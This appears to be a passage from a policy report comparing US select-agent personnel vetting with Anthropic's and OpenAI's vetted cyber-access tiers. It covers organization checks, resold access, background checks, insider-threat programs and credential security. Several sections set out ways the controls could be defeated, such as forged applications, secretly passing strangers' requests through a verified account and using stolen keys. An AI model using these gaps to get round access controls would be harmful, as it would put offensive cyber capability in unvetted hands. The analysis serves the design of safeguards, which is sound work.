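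Anthropic can check some promises remotely. Its developer console already keeps a workspace inactive if the settings for API keys, the codes that let software use a model, don't meet the tier's rules. Anthropic can't verify background checks or network filters this way, but an outside auditor could. Many larger companies already pay for security audits that Anthropic accepts as evidence of a security program. Requiring a new audit from every small testing firm would be a mistake, because it would mostly exclude honest firms with little money.

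A phone call would be much cheaper. Before granting Red Team Access, Anthropic could call the company on a number it found independently and ask the named team leader, or a senior officer, to confirm the application. For a small firm, it could call the two testers and a client, and have someone with penetration testing experience talk to them about a recent job. At an hour of calls per application, 1,000 applications would take one person about 25 working weeks, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford. The published steps don't include such a call, though reviewers may make some.

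The person who confirms the application could then serve as the organization's equivalent of a Responsible Official. Anthropic already asks for a security contact and an officer's sign-off when a firm wants to serve clients, and with little extra effort it could ask the same of firms that want access for internal use.

Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This short wait helps people who applied from the wrong account, a mistake Anthropic warns about, but it also lets a forger apply about 50 times a year. The company should keep the short wait but have reviewers compare each new application with the earlier ones and look more closely at any firm whose stated history changes.

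### Agents at unregistered sites

Registration works only for organizations that know they need to register. Since 2003, people have found select agents at unregistered sites at least 100 times, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary of a Federal Register notice from 8 September 2026. Often a scientist had left and nobody had taken over the samples. In other cases, the label carried an outdated name for the organism, or the laboratory had stopped using the organism decades before the rules existed.

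The CDC and APHIS want a separate document, Form 6, for reporting these finds. So far, people have reported them on a form designed for thefts, losses and releases, and the agencies did not track them consistently. The accompanying rule would require anyone holding an agent outside a registration or exemption to report it immediately. Public comments closed on 9 November. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) had already proposed requiring people to report a "discovery," meaning a find by someone who did not know the agent was there.

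One hundred finds in 23 years is about four a year, but this is a minimum because it excludes vials that nobody has found and vials that someone found and quietly destroyed. Form 6 should produce better counts, but it may not do much to stop people from quietly destroying what they find, since they may fear the civil or criminal penalties for failing to register. A promise not to punish people who promptly report an accidental find would probably help more than a better form.

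Unregistered laboratories also find select agents during routine work. They filed 23% of the CDC's reports of agents identified in samples in 2024 and 44% of APHIS's, roughly 360 reports in total. A laboratory that finds one has to notify the program and then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to someone who is registered. These cases are much less worrying than the forgotten vials, because the laboratory knows what it has and the law clearly sets out what it can do with it.

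A login or API key that still works after its owner has left the company is the AI equivalent of a forgotten vial. Companies that host AI models have a much better remedy than laboratories do, because they can make credentials expire every week. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept no keys at all. The two higher tiers already require organizations to turn keys off. Companies hosting models should also make accounts expire when nobody has used them for a month or two.

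### Shared and resold access

An approved organization can also deliberately let outsiders in. A version of this problem arose in the case of Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo who was charged with mail and wire fraud over bacteria from the same supplier that Harris had used. According to LA Weekly, prosecutors claimed that Kurtz and another man ordered the bacteria as if for the University of Pittsburgh, which had promised the supplier to keep them in its laboratory. The defense replied that this promise was at most a civil contract.

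The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Art or Bioterrorism?* identifies the two species as *Serratia marcescens* and *Bacillus atrophaeus*, neither of which is a select agent. Katsnelson's *Bioterror art case dismissed* reports that a federal judge eventually dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face." Kurtz was not like Harris, but his case shows why verifying an organization isn't enough. The university and its account were real, and the dispute was about whom the order was for.

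The AI companies also rely on contract terms here. OpenAI's rules from June 2026 banned approved customers from reselling access, building it into products for others or passing outsiders' requests through their accounts. A tester could work on a client's systems with explicit permission, but could not give the client access to the model.

Anthropic takes a more graduated approach. A firm that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service or product, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm can get approval for a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. It can also get approval for a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, as long as Anthropic keeps the data. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model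 themselves. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the program.

Anthropic's approach follows the same logic as the rule that anyone receiving a shipment of pathogens must be registered. The client of a managed service gets a report, much as a doctor gets a test result and not the bacteria. People who want to use Claude directly through another company's platform link their own accounts to Anthropic and apply themselves. This seems better than OpenAI's blanket ban, because many small companies will never have a security team and will depend on firms that do.

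Neither approach prevents cheating. An approved firm could secretly pass on requests from ten paying strangers, and the requests would all come from one verified account. Anthropic might notice a jump in traffic or an odd mix of targets, but a busy testing firm also has many targets. Detection would be even harder if the organization were exempt from data retention, because Anthropic would not have the old prompts to review. Anthropic should therefore be slow to grant these exemptions to firms whose main business is testing other people's systems.

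Anthropic and OpenAI could also have investigators try to buy access from resellers. Each successful purchase would identify an account to close, and repeating these attempts every few months would give the companies some idea of whether reselling was growing. The select agent program went more than twenty years without a consistent count of agents at unregistered sites. Anthropic and OpenAI could start counting resold accounts now and publish the figures.

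## Checking individuals before they get access

A legitimate laboratory can still hire someone dangerous, so the select agent rules also require an FBI security risk assessment of each person who seeks access. The AI companies also check individuals, but they check fewer of their users and in much less depth.

### What the FBI looks for

A security risk assessment starts when the laboratory's Responsible Official registers the person with the Federal Select Agent Program and gets an ID number for them. The applicant then sends the FBI a form called FD-961, along with fingerprints if it is their first time applying. According to *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2005), the form asks for basic details, such as a Social Security number and employer, and asks about convictions, drug use, immigration status, mental health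 and military discharge.

The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the records that analysts search. Analysts compare an applicant's fingerprints with criminal, military and immigration files, and with Canadian police data. They look for the applicant's name in arrest warrants, the no-fly list, records of people barred from buying guns, and mental health records from the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs. They also search court websites, a commercial database called Accurint, and classified FBI databases, which cover ongoing investigations.

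Federal law defines a restricted person as someone who:

- has a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or is under indictment for one
- is a fugitive from justice
- uses illegal drugs
- is in the United States unlawfully
- has a history of commitment to a mental institution, or a formal finding that they are a "mental defective," in the statute's words
- is a citizen of a country that the US government considers a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident
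- has a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
- belongs to or acts for a terrorist organization, or acts for the government of one of those countries

The CDC and APHIS may also deny access to anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent organization or working as a foreign agent, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*.

Some of these categories are stricter than they sound. For example, marijuana use in the past year disqualifies a person even in a state that has legalized it.

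The assessment involves no interview, credit report or calls to former employers. Even so, the Office of the Inspector General found that it covered some databases that investigators did not routinely search for a Top Secret clearance, including the veterans' mental health records. In 2003 the Defense Department asked to exempt 400 people who already had clearances. An interagency group refused because the law didn't allow exemptions.

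Approval lasts up to three years, and the FBI receives an automatic alert if the person is arrested during that time. Renewal requires a new form but usually no new fingerprints. People keep their ID number when they change jobs, and other laboratories can rely on a current approval without a second assessment. This is why the program's 8,902 approved people held 9,225 approvals at the end of 2024.

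### Eighteen people in 2024

The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and barred 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one fell into the mental health category. Four of the 18 appealed, and all four lost. From 2015 to 2023, the program barred between 10 and 30 people a year.

In 2024, 18 of 4,228 decisions were refusals, or about 0.4%. The rate for new applicants is probably higher, because the approvals include renewals and people added at a second laboratory. If a third of the people with access renewed that year, only about 1,200 approvals went to anyone else, and the refusal rate without renewals would be about 1.5% if all 18 refusals were of new applicants. The long-run rate is similar to the overall rate for 2024. By July 2024, the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments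 and restricted 500 people, or 0.6%.

None of this shows how many dangerous people the assessment has stopped. Nobody in the 2024 group was barred for suspected terrorism or for working for a foreign power. Of the 72 people the FBI had restricted by the end of 2004, one was listed as a foreign agent and none as a terrorist. An expired visa or an old conviction is weak evidence of whether someone plans an attack.

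The number of refusals could also understate the checks' effect. People who expect to fail may never apply, and a laboratory has little reason to hire a researcher it expects the FBI to reject. By the end of 2004, applicants or their laboratories had withdrawn 1,080 requests, 15 times the number of people restricted. Some applicants may have withdrawn to avoid the search, though ordinary job changes could explain many withdrawals. The program could roughly gauge deterrence by asking laboratories how often they decide not to put someone forward.

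No one knows how many people passed the check with bad intentions or developed them later. Larry Wayne Harris's wire fraud conviction would make him a restricted person today, but it came only after he bought the plague bacteria. To stop him beforehand, the government would have had to act on his ties to Aryan Nations.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

The AI programs may have to screen far more people than the laboratories do, and probably only a tiny share of them are malicious. In an invented example, 50,000 people apply for access and five of them plan to attack someone. A records check catches one of the five. It also wrongly bars about 200 of the other 49,995, or 0.4%, a figure borrowed from the laboratories.

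The company therefore turns away about 200 innocent people and lets in four attackers for each attacker it stops. One applicant in 10,000 was malicious, compared with about one approved user in 12,450, so the check makes the group only slightly safer.

Better evidence about intent would improve these results in two ways: the company could catch more attackers, and it could bar fewer innocent people.

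| Check | Attackers caught | Innocent people barred | Innocent people barred per attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records check | 1 of 5 | 200 | 200 |
| Catches more attackers | 4 of 5 | 200 | 50 |
| Makes a tenth as many errors | 1 of 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Does both | 4 of 5 | 20 | 5 |

A ratio of 200 innocent applicants barred for each attacker stopped can be acceptable. Suppose an attacker would do $10 million of damage, and losing access costs an innocent applicant $5,000. Barring 200 of them would cost $1 million, far less than the damage prevented. The four attackers who get in are a more serious problem, because the company can't reduce their number by tolerating more errors in a check that looks at the wrong evidence.

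One improvement that takes little work is to treat a bad record as a reason to look more closely. The company in the example would have 201 people to call. At half an hour each, that is about 100 hours, whereas calling all 50,000 applicants would take 25,000. If the calls cleared 90% of the innocent people, only 20 would lose access, although the attacker might also persuade the caller to clear him. The FBI can't do this for most of the laboratory categories, because the law leaves it little discretion, but AI companies are free to decide that a drug conviction from 20 years ago doesn't matter.

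Concentrating on the riskiest tier also helps, even without a better check. If 2,000 of the 50,000 applicants wanted permission to write exploits, and four of the five attackers were among them, the original check would bar about eight innocent people in that group and catch 0.8 attackers on average, or ten innocent people barred for each attacker caught.

### What the AI companies check

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the company Persona to verify identities. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The check usually takes less than five minutes. OpenAI's check is similar. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also runs know-your-customer checks, like those banks use, and looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

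Individuals who apply to OpenAI must be at least 18 and can get only Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier. Since October they have also needed a physical security key. The key makes it harder for someone else to take over a verified account, but it provides no evidence about the owner's intentions.

The ID check doesn't provide any either, since an attacker can show their own passport. It is still worth having because some attackers won't want to give their names, and a company that knows who someone is can stop them from coming back after a ban. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allows each person to verify only one account or organization, but an attacker could get around this by paying someone else to show ID. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI warns that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse."

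Many users inside organizations don't go through even this check. Anthropic verifies the person who submits the application, and an administrator can then add colleagues. Every user on its Team plan gets Defense Access automatically. The laboratories are much stricter, and even a cleaner needs approval or an escort to enter a room where select agents are within reach.

Anthropic's approach is reasonable for defensive work, where checking every user would cost a lot and prevent little harm. It is harder to defend for Red Team Access, where users can write exploits. Employers attest to background checks, but Anthropic's guide doesn't specify what those checks must include. OpenAI requires "stronger verification" for Daybreak Red but doesn't publish the details.

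The laboratories' history suggests that employers will interpret such a requirement very differently. The Office of the Inspector General reported that before the 2002 act, fewer than half of laboratories ran background checks on staff with access to select agents. About 80% of laboratories owned by companies and research institutes did, compared with less than 20% of state and university laboratories. The checks usually covered only basic criminal records.

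Anthropic should therefore set a minimum standard for these checks. It could require the employer to confirm each tester's identity, search criminal records where the law allows, and speak to a previous employer or client. It could also require the employer to repeat the check every three years. Speaking to a previous employer or client would cover something that the FBI's assessment leaves out.

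### Records that companies can't search

Neither company could reproduce the FBI's search. Private firms have no general access to police fingerprint files, classified databases or veterans' mental health records. Of the sources on the FBI's list, a company could realistically use only the public and commercial ones, such as court websites and Accurint. Even those are hard to use well, because many people share a name, and without fingerprints a company could easily attribute a stranger's conviction to an applicant. The FBI itself sometimes needed months to get court records in the program's early years.

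The law also limits background checks. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts when background-check firms may sell a report on someone. In the European Union, private companies generally need specific legal authorization to process criminal records. A global program that required the same criminal check for everyone would probably break the law somewhere.

The companies can use evidence that the FBI doesn't look for. They can see how an applicant has used their products, and they can ask for a record of security work. Five years of responsibly reporting flaws under one's own name is better evidence of good intent than a clean criminal record. Newcomers won't have a record of security work, so companies should count it in an applicant's favor but not require it.

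A government check would make most sense for Specialized Access, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids. Foreign intelligence services are an obvious threat there, and only the government can search its own files for their agents. If 100 organizations each had 25 users, the FBI would have 2,500 people to check, fewer than the laboratory approvals in 2024. The FBI would probably need new legal authority, and it should give Anthropic only a yes or no, much as it gives the CDC a result without sharing its investigation.

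The delay would be tolerable because applicants could work at a lower access tier while they waited. In 2005 the FBI usually finished an assessment within 45 days, which is 12–25% of a restricted model's likely lead.

### Refusals without reasons

Any check that turns away innocent people needs a way to correct mistakes. A laboratory worker can appeal a denial in writing within 180 days but remains barred in the meantime. Appeals sometimes succeed. By January 2005 the FBI had reversed the decision in 6 of the first 20, though all four appeals in 2024 failed. An applicant with a conviction can also win by getting a state or local government to expunge it.

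OpenAI offers individuals much less. Some applicants get another attempt at verification, but OpenAI says its support staff can't override a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Keeping some details secret is sensible, because an attacker could use them to prepare a better application. But an honest applicant can't correct an error without knowing roughly what it is. OpenAI could at least say whether the problem was the document, the account or the applicant's eligibility.

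After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, the company removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of getting back in. It apologized for the disruption. It would have been fairer to give those users a few weeks to verify again before cutting them off, except where an account looked suspicious.

### Foreign applicants

Foreign citizens can work with select agents, but when they apply they must be in the United States with a valid visa or permanent residence. A work permit alone isn't enough, because the FBI doesn't treat it as proof of lawful status.

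The AI programs are more open. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries, and OpenAI accepts them from a list of supported countries. OpenAI also accepts an American work permit as ID because it only needs to establish who the person is. Location can still exclude people, since Daybreak isn't available in every region.

The export control order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was much harsher. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't screen users by nationality, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, so it suspended both models for everyone.

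The shutdown hurt defenders such as ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which lost access to Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, a group of American organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate approval, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026).

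Anthropic's current ID check wouldn't fully solve this problem if it happened again. A driver's license usually doesn't show citizenship, and the company doesn't verify every member of an approved team. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic could ask employers to record which users are US citizens or permanent residents, so that a similar order would cut off only some users.

Screening people by nationality in normal times would be a mistake. Foreign intelligence services can recruit Americans, and a ban on foreigners would exclude many people who defend software that Americans use.

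### One check for several companies

A security researcher who wants to use models from both Anthropic and OpenAI has to pass two checks, even though Persona handles the ID step for both, and the results can differ. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher says Anthropic admitted them to its program at once, but OpenAI then rejected their individual application although the Persona step had succeeded. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason, but the researcher couldn't find out what it was.

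An independent body could build on the laboratories' ID number by checking a researcher once and issuing a digital credential, signed so that any AI company could confirm it was genuine. The credential might state that the holder is an adult, has a verified identity and passed a background check on a certain date. Each company would still decide whom to admit, but it wouldn't have to repeat the checks.

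With the right cryptography, the holder could prove these facts without revealing their name or passport number. Each company would see a different pseudonym for the same person, so companies couldn't combine their records. The pseudonym would stay the same within each company, so a banned user couldn't return under a new account. In cases of serious misuse, a court could order the issuer to reveal the name. Some mobile driver's licenses can already prove one fact, such as the holder's age, without showing the rest, but Anthropic and OpenAI reject digital IDs.

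A shared credential would save the most time for independent researchers and open-source maintainers, who have no employer to handle the paperwork. It would also let the issuer tell every company at once that a credential was no longer valid. But it wouldn't reveal anything about intent that the original check had missed, and an attacker who obtained one could use it to apply to every company. The issuer should therefore tie each credential to a physical security key. It would also need an appeals process, because a mistake could lock someone out of every company's models instead of just one company's.

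## Detecting insiders after access is granted

A records check covers only the past. It won't reveal a problem that someone has told only to a psychiatrist, or one that develops ten years into a job. The select agent rules on insiders grew out of one case, the anthrax letters of 2001.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died, including two postal workers. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail center in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

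Investigators spent part of the next seven years pursuing the wrong man, Steven Hatfill. He had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he had access to the Ames strain of anthrax found in the letters. By 2007, investigators had used genetic tests to trace the spores to a flask called RMR-1029. They ruled Hatfill out because the flask was kept in rooms he could not enter, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the institute, had created the spores in the flask and looked after them.

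The department concluded that Ivins sent the letters and acted alone. In the days before each mailing, he had worked by himself, late at night, in the laboratory that held the flask. He had not kept such hours before, nor did he afterward, and he could not explain them. His vaccine program was in trouble, and the attacks revived it. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he took a fatal overdose in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence.

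The genetic link is weaker than the department made it sound. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. If the flask was the source, someone must still have grown a new batch from it, which the committee estimated could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. A few late nights would therefore have been enough under the shortest estimate but not the longest.

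The committee did not review the rest of the evidence or give an opinion on Ivins's guilt. The case against him is strong but circumstantial. His record matters for screening even if he was innocent, because it should have kept him away from anthrax.

### What the Army could have known

After Ivins died, a federal judge authorized a panel of six psychiatrists and three other experts to study his sealed psychiatric records. *Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013), an essay on insider threats in pathogen research, summarizes the panel's findings. Over the 20 years before the attacks, Ivins had repeatedly broken into buildings and had told only his psychiatrists. The panel concluded that the Army could have anticipated and prevented the mailings.

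The Army had several chances to learn about this history. According to CBS News' *Panel*, Ivins saw a psychiatrist about a year before the institute hired him in 1980, and he named her on his disclosure forms. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although he had signed waivers allowing both. NTI's *Risky Business* adds that he wrote question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on his clearance forms, and nobody asked what he meant. Letters from his therapists went unread because of their "length and illegibility."

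The attacks did not lead the Army to re-examine Ivins. The military granted him a security clearance in September 2004. He presumably passed the FBI's assessment too, because the law had required it since 2003 and he worked with anthrax until November 2007, when agents searched his house. He kept access to other laboratories until March 2008, when he lost it for failing to report an accident promptly. Colleagues noticed his decline in those final months, including a black eye from a drunken fall, but many told no one in authority.

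The panel had hindsight, and The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* notes that its chairman was a longtime FBI consultant. Some of Ivins's colleagues still believed he was innocent. The panel also claimed less than the headlines suggested. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) reports that the panel drew up no profile of a bioterrorist and that none of its members thinks such a profile exists. Its findings support following up specific facts, such as a history of burglary, but not screening everyone for a dangerous personality.

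### How a personnel reliability program works

A personnel reliability program keeps checking whether people with access are trustworthy and fit for the work. The method comes from the nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and under Regulation 50-1 the Army applies it to people who work with pathogens.

*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes how workers are vetted at laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses. An official has to certify each worker before they get access, based on a background investigation, a medical examination and a review of the person's behavior. The medical examination can include a urine test for drugs and alcohol and a behavioral health screening. Health checks generally take one to two months, and the background investigation takes between three months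 and two years.

Monitoring continues as long as a person has access. Workers report changes in their own health, and supervisors and colleagues report anything that makes them doubt someone's reliability. The certifying official can suspend access while investigating a report, then restore it or end it permanently. Suspension isn't always a punishment. Someone taking strong painkillers after surgery, for example, might stay out of the laboratory for a few weeks.

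All of this depends on people reporting what they notice, which they often don't. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned some of them to look out if a holy war came. The plants' rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

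Bunn and Sagan also explain why people stay silent. Army officers had heard Major Nidal Hasan, a psychiatrist, justify suicide bombing, but they gave him good reviews. Removing him would have meant a long and tedious procedure, he was about to transfer to Fort Hood anyway, and some feared that disciplining a Muslim officer would look discriminatory. In November 2009 he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood. A rule that requires reporting won't change much if a report mostly makes trouble for the person who files it. A short suspension that carries no blame helps because it lets a colleague raise a concern without ending someone's career.

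### The lighter duties for Tier 1 laboratories

Most laboratories have never had to run a program like the Army's. The 2012 rules that created Tier 1 require laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess each person's suitability before giving access and to keep assessing it afterward. These laboratories must also brief their staff on insider threats every year. Each laboratory writes its own procedures, and its Responsible Official decides when to grant, suspend or end access. The rules do not require drug tests, psychological examinations or credit checks.

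In practice, coworkers do much of the monitoring. In *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, Jonsson, Cole and colleagues (2013) advise everyone with access to watch for aggression, depression, high stress and suspicious behavior. But a graduate student whose experiments keep failing could easily show two of these signs without being a threat.

Someone therefore has to judge which signs matter, and the rules don't ensure that this person knows how. Culp points out that the government's guidance lists worrying factors without explaining how to interpret them or suggesting a role for mental health professionals. A draft of the rules would have required Responsible Officials to have appropriate training and expertise, but the government dropped the requirement after public comments. That was a mistake, because a biosafety officer shouldn't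 have to decide alone whether a depressed colleague is dangerous. A laboratory could arrange to call a psychologist when needed at very little cost.

### The dispute over a national program

The FBI's conclusion about Ivins led to calls for much more scrutiny of researchers. According to Rutgers NJMS, a working group ordered by the Bush administration recommended more frequent security screening, random drug tests and closer monitoring of researchers' physical and mental health.

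Two expert panels disagreed in 2009. One of them, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), called a formal national personnel reliability program unnecessary "at this time" in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, mainly because it found very little evidence that the extra assessments could identify people who pose an insider threat. It also judged from history that the threat was small, and thought a burdensome program might do more harm than an insider would. Talented young scientists could choose other fields, research could leave universities or the country, and researchers cut off from their peers might become more of a risk.

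The board was wrong to treat the low rate of FBI refusals as evidence that laboratories screen their own people extremely well. Ivins presumably passed the FBI's check himself, so we can learn almost nothing about people like him from a low refusal rate.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) focused on the statistics of screening for rare threats. It used an example from an earlier study of lie detectors: a fairly accurate test screens 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies.

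| How the test is set | Spies caught | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees failed per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | About 200 |
| To limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | About 40 | About 20 |

No setting solves the problem, because any setting that avoids flagging loyal employees also misses most spies. The council's committee still did not rule out drug tests for people who work with the most dangerous agents. It lacked evidence that testing would significantly reduce insider threats, but thought illegal drug use revealed something about a person's judgment.

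These numbers are a good argument against giving everyone the same test. They are a weaker argument against following up a specific report, because among people who pose no insider threat, far fewer have committed a string of burglaries than would fail a lie detector test. In his last weeks, Ivins threatened during group therapy to kill coworkers. The expert panel believed that only his involuntary commitment prevented a mass shooting.

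Like the lie detector, vaguer warning signs can flag many more innocent people than saboteurs. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% of whom had already worried supervisors or coworkers. The figure leaves out everyone who caused the same worry and never did anything, so it doesn't prove that watching people works. If 5% of innocent employees worried a colleague in a given year, an organization of 10,000 with ten saboteurs would have about 500 innocent people to consider alongside the ten. A manager can talk to each of them, but it would be wrong to bar them all.

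Culp accuses both 2009 panels of a double standard because they demanded evidence for intrusive measures but offered little for the "culture of responsibility" they preferred, in which colleagues look out for one another and troubled researchers step back voluntarily. The Army gives its microbiologists random drug tests, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives its microbiologists annual psychological assessments. He writes that nobody has explained why universities doing high-risk work should be exempt. He also sees hardly any evidence that scientists would leave over such measures, and cites a Defense Science Board finding that nuclear weapons staff widely accept "extremely intrusive monitoring."

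The charge of a double standard is fair, especially since Ivins's colleagues stayed silent. The comparison with nuclear weapons staff is less convincing, because people who dislike intrusive monitoring can avoid those jobs from the start, while a biologist who dislikes it can switch to a different microbe. Culp also asks whether anyone would defend the present rules if an insider had killed 5,000 people instead of five. Probably no one would, but that shows only how valuable a working program would be.

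Better evidence will be hard to get. NSABB (2008) warned that it is difficult to know what a reliability program has prevented. Insider attacks are also so rare that comparing laboratories with and without such a program might take decades. Tier 1 laboratories could at least report how many people they suspend each year, why, and how many of the concerns prove justified. These reports would provide a false-alarm rate, which neither side had in 2009.

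A two-person rule doesn't require anyone to predict behavior. Nobody works alone with the most dangerous agents, so Ivins could not have spent those nights by himself. The microbiologist Richard Ebright, whom Culp quotes, wanted the 2012 rules to include one. Researchers at a 2009 public consultation held by NSABB mostly opposed the idea, and it would take up a second person's time. It can also fail. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland took £26 million by kidnapping the families of two bank managers who had to open a vault together. Still, for the few agents that could cause mass casualties, there is a better case for a two-person rule than for psychological testing, because the rule works even when the dangerous person seems normal.

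### Stolen accounts and malicious employees

An AI company never meets most of its customers' staff, so it can't notice that a tester has started drinking or fallen out with the boss. But it can see the tester's requests, and therefore knows more about the tester's work than a laboratory manager knows about that of a scientist working alone at night.

Most of the security conditions that Anthropic and OpenAI set for their cyber programs are aimed at an outsider who takes over an honest employee's account. Few of them do much about an employee who turns malicious.

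| Control | Against a stolen account | Against a malicious employee |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Stops most theft of login details | No effect |
| Short-lived credentials | Shorten the time a stolen credential works | Help mainly after the person leaves |
| Managed devices | Make it harder to plant malicious software | Give the employer a record of what the person did |
| Approved network addresses | Block use from the thief's own computer | Keep the person on the company's network |
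| Seat limits and named teams | Leave fewer accounts to steal | Leave fewer people who could turn |
| Behavioral assessment | No effect | May catch some people |

In a typical phishing attack, a fake login page captures someone's password and one-time code, and the attacker uses both immediately. A physical security key prevents this because its response works only for the real site's address. OpenAI requires individual users to have a key whose secret nobody can copy, so a passkey saved in a phone or password manager doesn't count. OpenAI checks the key's model automatically at registration, and users who no longer have a qualifying key can lose access.

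Anthropic relies on organizations to attest that their logins resist phishing, and it will extend this condition to Defense Access on 15 December 2026. OpenAI checks this automatically, which is better. Anthropic could do the same for people who log in to it directly, but many large companies run their own login systems.

A thief who doesn't have an account's key may claim to have lost it. OpenAI makes anyone recovering an individual account wait 48 hours, and its support staff can't reset the password or remove the protection, so a thief can't get in by persuading them. As a result, an honest user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. That risk seems acceptable for accounts with special cyber access, as long as the company warns people to keep a spare key.

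Software needs credentials too. A seven-day API key stolen halfway through its life still works for three and a half days, long enough to write an exploit. Anthropic therefore recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a short-lived credential. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. An attacker who controls an employee's laptop could get around both measures, which is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that Specialized Access teams use managed devices with malware protection.

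### Limiting the damage a trusted user can do

An employee who logs in with their own key on their own work laptop passes all of these checks. Seat limits help a little. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, an organization with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one. The chance falls to about 0.75% with Red Team Access's 75 seats and about 0.25% with Specialized Access's 25.

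The caps do less for the program as a whole because they don't limit the number of organizations. If 1,000 organizations each filled 75 seats, they would have 75,000 users, and seven or eight would be malicious.

Anthropic counts every administrator toward the cap, which gives organizations a reason to have few of them. This is useful because a malicious or hacked administrator could add other people. The rule that only members of the named team may join is harder to enforce, because Anthropic doesn't ask for a list of members in its instructions. If an administrator added a friend from accounting, Anthropic couldn't check him against a list. Anthropic should ask for the names, which would fit on two pages for a team of 75. OpenAI already keeps lists of approved users for organizations.

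In the sabotage study that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a firing, a demotion or a dispute with the employer. These events are much easier to spot than a troubled mind, and the employer knows about them first. Anthropic and OpenAI should require customers to remove an employee's cyber access before telling them they have been fired, and to consider suspending it during a serious dispute. Removing access to a hosted model takes minutes. Single sign-on, which gives each employee one login for all company systems, makes this even easier because disabling that login removes all of the employee's access at once. Anthropic requires single sign-on only for Specialized Access and should extend the requirement to Red Team Access.

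The companies could also borrow two practices from the Tier 1 rules, a yearly briefing and a named person who can suspend a colleague immediately. A one-hour briefing for a full Red Team group would take 75 hours of staff time a year. The briefing should cover when to report a colleague and what happens after a report, because colleagues stayed silent in the cases of Ivins, Hasan and Mobley.

Programs that vet AI users should not ask customers for medical reviews, drug tests or psychological assessments. The evidence that these work is weak even in laboratories, where a mistake could start an epidemic. Privacy law differs between countries, and an AI company has no way to judge whether a customer's psychologist is competent. People might also avoid treatment for fear of losing their jobs.

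The full Army model makes more sense inside the AI companies. Ivins had made the spores and kept the flask, whereas a customer never holds the model. The engineers who can copy a model's files are in the most similar position. An AI company hires these engineers and works with them every day, so it has the knowledge about them that it lacks about customers' staff, and it can suspend them. It should also require two people to approve any copying of the files. The same rule would suit admissions to the highest access tier, where a single corrupt reviewer could otherwise let an attacker in.

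## Inspecting laboratories and monitoring model use

The Federal Select Agent Program sends inspectors to laboratories because screening people doesn't show whether a laboratory locks its freezers or tracks what is in them. It also requires laboratories to report their own accidents. The AI companies' published rules don't mention visits to customers, but a company that hosts a model can directly monitor much of the work customers do with it.

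### What inspectors look at

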